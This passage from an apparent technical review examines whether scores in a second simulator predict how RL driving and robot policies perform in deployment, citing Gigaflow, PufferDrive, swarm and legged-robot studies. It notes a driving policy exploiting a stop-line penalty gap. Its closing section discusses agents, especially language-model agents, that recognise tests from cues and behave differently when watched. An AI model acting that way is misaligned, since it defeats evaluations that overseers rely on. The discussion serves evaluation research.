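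Steps 2 and 3 do different jobs, because a native agent can't detect a scrambled interface. If the translator swaps two joint angles, an agent trained on the swapped angles learns to read them in that order. A scripted controller will usually fail, because it needs each input to mean what its author intended. It has also learned nothing from either simulator, so it can't have picked up the quirks of one. Comparing the results narrows down the cause of a failure.

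| Native agent | Scripted controller | What to suspect when the transferred agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works in both simulators | The agent relies on something in its training simulator |
| Works | Works only in the training simulator | The interface, or a large change in the dynamics |
| Fails | Works in both simulators | Native training was too short or badly tuned, so $T$ has no reliable denominator |
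| Fails | Works only in the training simulator | The test may be impossible, or its scorer broken |

The scripted controller needs some margin for error. If its author stopped tuning it as soon as it worked in the training simulator, it can overfit in the same way as a trained agent.

Step 4 can mislead when two differences are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the lower friction and the longer delay would each make the robot fall. Restoring only the friction doesn't help, because the delay still makes the robot fall, and restoring only the delay doesn't help because of the friction. An evaluator might wrongly rule out both. The evaluator should therefore also add one difference at a time to the training simulator, where either one makes the robot fall. If only the combination is harmful, adding either difference alone does no damage, but restoring either one prevents the fall.

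### One driver in three simulators

The best-known test of this kind for driving is in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Apple, built Gigaflow, a fast simulator like TerraZero in which one policy controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, with no recordings of human drivers. The team then ran it, without further training, in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which is based on real journeys recorded by Waymo.

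These simulators have different criteria for good driving, as well as different maps and traffic. The CARLA scores below are for its official testing routes.

| | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one test | 1–3 km, several minutes | Under 100 m, up to 14 seconds | Under 100 m, 8 seconds |
| Other cars | Follow rules, with some scripted surprises | Follow the centre of their lane | Follow the paths of recorded drivers |
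| Running a red light | Costs nearly as much as hitting a car | Costs nothing | Costs nothing |
| Best earlier score | 90 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 93.8 | 99.16 |

The earlier systems had been trained or designed for their own benchmarks, so they can stand in for native agents. Gigaflow beat all of them, so its normalised score is slightly above 1 in each simulator. In CARLA, the earlier system was a hand-written expert controller that, like Gigaflow, had access to the exact positions of all traffic.

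Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one. They divided the distance driven by the distance the human drivers covered, capped the result at 1, and multiplied it by the share of scenarios without a fault. (The paper's formula counts only scenarios with both a collision and a departure from the road, but the reported 99.16% fits a count of scenarios with either.) By the same rule, the recorded human drivers would score at least 99.07%. The best possible score is probably not much higher, because some scenarios begin with two road users overlapping.

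The team also examined the failures. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two happened because other cars ran red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team considered five of them avoidable. In CARLA, the team attributed 33% of infractions to gridlock caused by the simulator's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights.

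Researchers who judge their own agent's collisions have a reason to be lenient, although this team published videos of every reported infraction so that others could check. The team also inspected only failures. Flaws in a test can produce undeserved passes too, such as when the policy runs a red light in nuPlan without penalty, and looking at collisions doesn't reveal them.

They did handle one simulator fault well. In CARLA, a pedestrian who had been in a collision could end up in a corrupted state and cause further false collisions. They removed such pedestrians and reran the competing systems in the repaired version, so the repair could not favour their own agent.

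The test is easier than it first appears for two reasons. First, the policy trained on 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, so CARLA's roads were not new to it. Second, the translator contained a full copy of Gigaflow, the training simulator, and rebuilt each scene there so that the policy received its observations in the usual form. nuPlan requires a planned path, so the translator ran the scene forward in this copy with the policy controlling every vehicle, then submitted the path taken by the car being tested. The predictions about other traffic therefore came from the training simulator, and the score measures the policy and translator together.

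Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for using synthetic maps and for giving all agents the same dynamics. The second criticism is only partly right, because all agents share one model of how a vehicle moves, but training varied their size, top speed and response to the controls.

### PufferDrive: where 64 points went

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach at a much smaller scale. They trained two policies in PufferDrive, another fast simulator for driving, on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use them in a real car. One policy uses a Deep Sets network and the other a Transformer, and each is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's.

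| Policy | CARLA score | Route completed | Infraction multiplier | Waymax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 | 93.61% |
| Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 | 96.35% |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 | 99.16% |

On CARLA's testing routes, the Transformer scored 29, which is 64 points less than Gigaflow. The routes are evidently drivable with this kind of information, because Gigaflow and the hand-written expert both managed it. CARLA's built-in agent, the simplest available baseline, also scored 29.

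The policies reached even these scores only because training varied the steering and acceleration. Early policies steered too much or too little, since a car in CARLA responds to commands in a more complicated way than one in PufferDrive. The researchers then multiplied every command in training by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy couldn't see the factor, so it had to watch how the car responded and correct for it. The improvement identifies control as the cause of the early failure. But the researchers changed the policies rather than the test, so the early policies still fail in CARLA, and the scores in the table are for new ones.

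CARLA's score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. It helps to read the two parts separately because they can offset each other. A car that gets stuck early completes less of the route but also has fewer chances to run a red light. The Transformer drove much further than Deep Sets but committed more infractions, so their scores were almost equal.

The Transformer's most common offence was running red lights. The researchers watched 110 of these violations and found two causes. The main one, which accounted for about 84%, was that the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. PufferDrive penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that is past the line but not yet fully inside the intersection when the light turns red, so it recorded violations even when the policy followed the rule it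 had learned.

The other 16% were real faults. In PufferDrive, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so the policy had learned to avoid the penalty by swerving round the line into the oncoming lane. The agent that ran through the wall used the same kind of exploit. Scores on new PufferDrive maps would not have revealed the fault, because the scorer does not count the manoeuvre as an offence.

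The difference in rules does not explain everything. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow's training treated red lights similarly, yet Gigaflow committed almost no violations in CARLA. They have no explanation for this. Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps, so the position of the stop lines may have helped.

Stop-sign violations show a similar mixture. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers didn't penalize the car for driving past one. They watched 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. To test whether the policy used the stop lines at all, the researchers ran 63 scenarios in the Tartu simulation with the lines visible and then hidden, and the car's behaviour changed in only one scenario.

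After finding a mismatch like this, an evaluator can score the same episodes twice, once under the second simulator's rules and once under the training rules. If the shares above hold on the testing routes, removing the offences that were legal in training would cut the Transformer's red-light rate from 2.20 to about 0.35, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow.

The results look very different on Waymax, where the Transformer scored less than three points below Gigaflow, partly because the Waymax score doesn't account for red lights and stop signs. The scores are also bunched near the top. The Transformer lost 3.65 points and Gigaflow 0.84, so the Transformer failed more than four times as often. Some of its failures were again caused by the simulator. In about 20% of the 56 that the researchers inspected, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of the car or inside it.

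The length of the test also affects the score. Each Waymax scenario lasts eight seconds, and a four-minute drive contains 30 such periods. If a policy failed independently in each period at its Waymax rate, the Transformer would complete 33% of four-minute drives without a fault ($0.9635^{30}$) and Gigaflow 78%. This comparison is rough, because real failures are not independent and a CARLA route continues after most infractions. But a gap of three points over eight seconds can become a gap of 45 over four minutes, even if both simulators define a fault in the same way.

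## Whether the score predicts performance in deployment

Sisask and colleagues hope to run their driving policies in a real car in Tartu. Their Transformer did badly in CARLA and well in Waymax, and it is hard to tell from either result how well it would drive on real roads. The case for testing in a second simulator depends on its scores predicting performance in deployment better than scores on held-out levels do, which an experiment could settle.

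### The deciding comparison

The experimenter would train many policies and score each one on held-out levels from the training simulator, in a second simulator, and in deployment. The better of the two simulator tests is the one whose ranking of the policies is closer to their ranking in deployment.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If no policies tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

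where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here is an invented example with five policies.

| Policy | Held-out levels | Second simulator | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% (1st) | 40% (4th) | 35% (4th) |
| B | 97% (2nd) | 75% (2nd) | 70% (1st) |
| C | 95% (3rd) | 62% (3rd) | 50% (3rd) |
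| D | 93% (4th) | 80% (1st) | 60% (2nd) |
| E | 90% (5th) | 20% (5th) | 10% (5th) |

For the held-out levels, the ranks differ from deployment by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. For the second simulator, the squares add up to 2 and $\rho = 0.9$. A team that deployed the top-scoring policy would choose A based on the held-out levels and D based on the second simulator. In deployment, A succeeds 35% of the time and D succeeds 60% of the time, slightly less than B.

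Five policies are too few to prove much. A random ranking would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders), and 0.3 or more about a third of the time.

Rank correlation ignores how much two misranked policies differ in real performance. Robotics researchers therefore often add the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains. For each policy, they find the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. In the example, the average is 22 percentage points for the held-out levels and 4 for the second simulator.

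The choice of policies matters as much as their number. If half of them are barely trained, almost any test will rank those below the finished ones, and both correlations will be high. Comparing policies that all do well on held-out levels would be more useful, since those are the ones a team would consider deploying. The experimenter also needs enough trials in deployment. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70% and each gets 20 trials, the measured difference has a standard error of 15 points, so the ranking measured in deployment will often be wrong.

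No published study seems to have made this comparison in full with an independently written second simulator. Some have made parts of it.

### A thousand controllers for robot swarms

The largest of these studies, *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022), used small two-wheeled robots that work in groups. Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, along with their scores on real robots. Some controllers were neural networks, some combined ready-made behaviours, and people had written the rest. All the automatically designed ones came from the same simulation model. Ligot and Birattari reran every controller in the original model, in one altered model and in models with randomly chosen settings. Because these runs used the starting positions from the robot experiments, the score in the original model is roughly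 a held-out score.

| Where the simulated score came from | Median error | Pairs ranked correctly | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 47% | 0.26 |
| Altered model | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |
| One random model per controller | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |

The error is the difference between the simulated and real scores, divided by the real score and then squared. An error of 1.00 means the prediction was off by as much as the real score, and 0.26 means it was off by about half the real score. Regret is the share of performance lost by picking, from a pair of controllers, the one with the better simulated score.

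The altered model predicted the size of the real scores much better than the original model, but ranked agents only slightly better. The improvement in ranking came almost entirely from pairs of agents from different families of methods, such as a neural network and a hand-written controller. The altered model ranked 67.3% of these pairs correctly, and the original model 51%. Within a family, all three kinds of score ranked between 44.9% and 46.0% of pairs correctly, which is below chance. The altered model would therefore not have helped an evaluator choose between two neural networks.

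Neural networks lost the most performance in the move to real robots. The original model's median error for them was almost 26, which corresponds to a simulated score about six times the real one. The altered model reduced this error to 1. The original model was already accurate for the other two families, with errors of 0.1 or less.

The altered model might have predicted better because it was more realistic. To test this, Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers, half in each model, and ran them on robots. With a neural-network method, performance fell by 81% from simulation to reality for controllers designed in the original model and by 86% for those designed in the altered one. With a method that combines ready-made behaviours, it fell by 29% and 25%, respectively. So the altered model was no better for designing controllers. It probably predicted better because the earlier controllers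 had not adapted to it, as one would expect from the argument for a second simulator.

The altered model used the same simulator, ARGoS, with more noise in the wheels and some sensors. A controller that exploited a fault in ARGoS's collision code could have done so in every model. The team had also chosen the altered settings by trial and error to reproduce an earlier result on real robots, so the model contained some information about reality. The random models are a fairer comparison in this respect, although the team had also hand-tuned the range they came from. Taking the median score from 50 random models reduced the error from 0.41 to about 0.30, but the improvement beyond ten models was not significant. How much a random model differed from the original had almost no correlation with how well it predicted.

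### A quadruped scored in MuJoCo

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained four walking policies in Isaac Gym and scored them in MuJoCo, a separate physics engine, with a set of tests called RoboGauge. They also ran the policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Their own policy, the first in the table, combines several small networks.

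| Policy | RoboGauge score in MuJoCo | Withstood a sideways pull | Steps climbed on tile stairs | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.671 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The MuJoCo scores ranked the four policies correctly for the sideways pull ($\rho = 1$) and swapped one neighbouring pair for the stairs ($\rho = 0.8$). In Isaac Gym, the team's own policy did not always reach the hardest terrain during training, so training progress might not have identified the best policy. These results are encouraging, but a random ranking of four policies would be perfect one time in 24. Training progress also differs from a held-out score, and the methods trained with different speed limits.

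The team also compared measurements from both simulators with those from the real robot. Averaged over four movements, MuJoCo was closer on five of six measures, including turning accuracy and power use. Isaac Gym was closer on the sixth, forward and sideways speed, with an average error of 0.022 against MuJoCo's 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the comparison used only one policy, which the team picked because it had done well in training and badly on the robot. Picking it for that reason biases the comparison against the training simulator.

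### Two simulators that have to agree

*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) compared two driving simulators, separately and together, with a third that stood in for the real vehicle. The first two were BeamNG, where vehicles can bend, and Udacity's simulator, where they are rigid. The third was a detailed simulation of a 1:16 scale electric car. The researchers generated 10,260 tests of networks that keep a car in its lane, sorted the roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve, and measured how often the car left its lane on each kind of road.

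The researchers combined the two simulators by multiplying their failure rates, so a kind of road counted as dangerous only if the car failed there in both. For one network, the correlation with failures in the stand-in was 0.650 for BeamNG, 0.583 for Udacity and 0.710 for the combination. Across six networks, the combination did better than either simulator for four, fell between them for one and did worse than both for one.

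A rule like this could filter out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. But multiplying also hides a real weakness that only one simulator can reveal, which is a risk in safety testing. The study also doesn't make the deciding comparison, because it ranks roads rather than policies, and its networks trained on images from all three simulators, so none of the simulators was unfamiliar.

### When one simulator is enough

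People who can correct the training simulator may not need a second one. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made a 3D scan of a laboratory and loaded it into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They tested nine navigation models in the simulated laboratory and on a wheeled robot in the real one.

With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success on a real robot was only 0.18. This was mainly because agents had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which let them cut through spaces where a robot could not go. The real robot stopped on contact. Testing in held-out Habitat rooms would not have revealed this problem, because the simulator allowed sliding there too.

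After the researchers changed a few settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of models ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best match for these nine models, so the match could be worse for new ones. They also needed a real robot to identify which settings to change. Testing in a second simulator where walls stop the robot would have revealed a problem without a real one.

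Later work on robot arms often reports higher correlations, but usually for policies trained on real recordings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for such policies. Its designers argued that a simulator should preserve the relative performance of policies. The simulator is the new environment for these policies, so they have had no chance to learn its faults, which removes the main reason for distrusting a simulated score.

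*DREAM* (2026) also trained policies on real demonstrations, then tested them in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, and the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality on both. But only three policies were tested on each task, and a random ranking of three would be correct one time in six. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks using a learned simulator. The comparison included half-trained versions of its four policies, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

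*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing objects, but less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

Correlations between simulated and real results can be much weaker for individual attempts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real attempt with a simulated one from the same starting position, and notes that the two outcomes may not agree well. To get a steadier prediction, it averages the results of simulations run from 20 positions within a 2 cm square. A simulator can therefore rank policies well but still be unreliable at predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed.

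Two studies involve policies with some connection to a simulator. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared a humanoid policy trained on real data with one trained on simulated data.

| Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 31% | 40% |
| Simulated | 39% | 35% |

Each policy came first in the environment that its data came from. This could be luck, or it could be the same kind of advantage that makes scores from a training simulator misleading. Even with 100 robot trials per policy, a five-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about seven points.

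In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control programs for a humanoid robot. For each of two tasks, the researchers chose the three programs with the highest simulated success and ran each one 15 times on the robot. The best program for each task succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one and 66.7% on the other, close to their simulated rates, but some of the others succeeded less often than in simulation. The researchers attribute these drops to differences in contact and in how well the robot followed small speed commands. They had already used the simulator to screen out the weak programs, and it was less useful for distinguishing between the strong ones.

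### Predicting transfer from old recordings

Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found a way to use real data without running each new policy on the robot. Alongside the policy, they train a second network on the same simulated experience. It learns to predict the change in state, $\Delta s_t$, from the current state and action. They then show it recordings from the real robot and calculate

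$$M = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log f_\theta(\Delta s_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to what actually happened. A low $M$ means that reality looks familiar to a network with this training. The hope is that it will then look familiar to the policy too.

The test used a robot hand that turns a block. Eight policies from three training runs each got 20 attempts and averaged between 1.55 and 3.95 successful rotations. The rank correlation between $M$ and real performance, calculated from the published figures, is 0.81. Ranking the policies by training time gives 0.48, so $M$ predicted performance better than the obvious guess that longer training helps. In one run, $M$ levelled off while the training simulator's variety kept growing, and the robot's performance did not improve significantly either.

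The metric is less reliable for close comparisons. Among five older policies trained with the same algorithm, two had values of 59.4 and 59.5 but averaged 30.7 and 16.5 rotations. The metric also describes the training data more than the policy. Two policies with the same kind of simulated experience would probably get similar values, even if only one of them relied on a fault in the simulator.

Running a policy in a second simulator tests that policy but produces no real data. The two methods could be combined, and they might fail in different cases. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulated tests in nine variations of MuJoCo and found an almost perfect linear relationship between the metric and performance. Those tests changed the settings of one simulator, so they do not show whether the metric would predict transfer to another engine.

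### Unseen colours in the same simulator

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that a second simulator may be unnecessary. Its experiments use a robot finger that reaches for a cube. The researchers first trained image encoders, networks that compress a camera picture into ten numbers, on pictures of cubes in eight colours. They then used these numbers to train policies in simulation, with cubes in only four of the colours.

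The researchers tested the policies in simulation with three sets of colours: familiar colours, colours that only the encoder had seen, and colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had seen. Scores on the first set correlated with scores on the second but not the third. The researchers then ran 960 of the policies on the real robot without further training. Policies that did better on the third set in simulation also tended to do better on the robot. Changing one property of the training simulator therefore produced a score that helped predict performance in deployment.

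This is compatible with the argument for a second simulator, because the biggest change on the real robot was probably in the camera images, and new colours test whether the encoder can handle unfamiliar images. Reaching for a cube involves little contact, so a different physics engine might have added nothing to the test. A second simulator with similar graphics could have predicted performance on the real robot less well than changing the cube's colour to purple.

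But the researchers had to know what to vary. For a task where the difficulty lies in contact, such as walking, a test with new colours would presumably predict very little about real performance. The study did not include a second simulator, so it cannot show whether one would have ranked the policies better. Adding one would come close to settling the question, because the study has real results for all 960 policies.

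### MuJoCo before hardware

Many robotics teams routinely test policies in a second simulator. Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) describe a typical version in *Humanoid-Gym*. They train walking policies in Isaac Gym, which is fast, and then test them in MuJoCo, which they consider slower but more accurate. They then run the policies on two real humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

Gu and colleagues first adjusted MuJoCo to match the real robot. When the simulated and real robots swung a leg in the same smooth wave, their joint angles were nearly identical, and the knee and ankle moved more like the real ones in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. They conclude that researchers without a robot can use MuJoCo to check their policies. The real robots walked using the policies from the study, but the paper doesn't report how many policies passed or failed at each stage.

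Later projects vary the procedure. *Booster Lab* (2026) runs its policies in MuJoCo and then in Webots, another robot simulator, before trying them on hardware. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same observation and control code for its simulator check and the real robot, so the check can catch mistakes in that code. But the motion policy it demonstrates was trained on MjWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, so the physics would change little in a check in ordinary MuJoCo.

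Some teams draw stronger conclusions from a pass. *GBC* (2025) takes a humanoid's success in MuJoCo as a sign of "strong potential" on the real robot. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) calls MuJoCo a stronger test than Isaac Lab because its contact settings are stricter and, in the team's view, closer to real hardware. Their humanoid always got up in MuJoCo when undisturbed, but under pushes of more than 100 newtons it recovered less than 25% of the time when it started on its back or sitting. These results show a weakness in simulation, but without matching pushes on a real robot, they are not evidence that the real robot shares it.

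The check makes sense as a safety gate even if it predicts deployment performance poorly. Running a policy in MuJoCo first often exposes swapped joints or a wrong action rate within seconds, before a fall in the laboratory can break an expensive robot. But to learn whether passing predicts success, researchers also need to know how policies that fail the check perform on the real robot.

To judge whether a simulator check predicts performance on the real robot, a team needs to know how the rejected policies would have done, as well as how the passing ones did. Suppose a team checks 100 policies in MuJoCo, and 48 of the 60 that pass (80%) walk on the real robot. If 32 of the 40 rejected policies (also 80%) would have walked too, the check provided no information about which policies work. If only 8 would have walked, it was very informative. The team can't tell which is true because it never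 ran the rejected policies on the robot. It could find out by running a random sample of them with the robot hanging from a safety harness. The same problem affects reports that a policy passed in several simulators and then walked on a robot, as PolySim's policy did.

Repeated use can also weaken the check. In *Booster Lab*, failures in MuJoCo or Webots can lead the team to change the training and try again. This is a sensible way to build a better robot, but after enough rounds the test simulator has in effect become part of the training, because the team has chosen a policy that suits it. A fair estimate would need a simulator that played no part in those decisions.

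### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent follows the same policy in tests as in deployment. Suppose instead that it behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises both simulators as tests, it may pass in both, and the scores will not measure how it behaves when it believes it is not being tested. Adding more simulators does not help unless the agent mistakes one of them for the real world.

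A walking policy that has a memory and trained in several physics engines might learn to identify each engine from small regularities, such as a sensor that reads exactly zero when the robot is still, and use a different gait in each. The effect would be similar to recognizing a test, even though the policy has no concept of one, because none of those gaits would have to work on a real robot.

The possibility that an agent recognises a test and behaves differently is more serious for language-model agents. Their training text includes descriptions of benchmarks and simulators, and they can reason about what kind of environment they are in. Test environments written by different people can share cues such as placeholder names, unusually tidy tasks and an obvious scorer. An evaluator can remove some of these cues and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A change means the original score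 was misleading, but an agent whose behaviour stays the same may still be responding to a cue the evaluator has not noticed.
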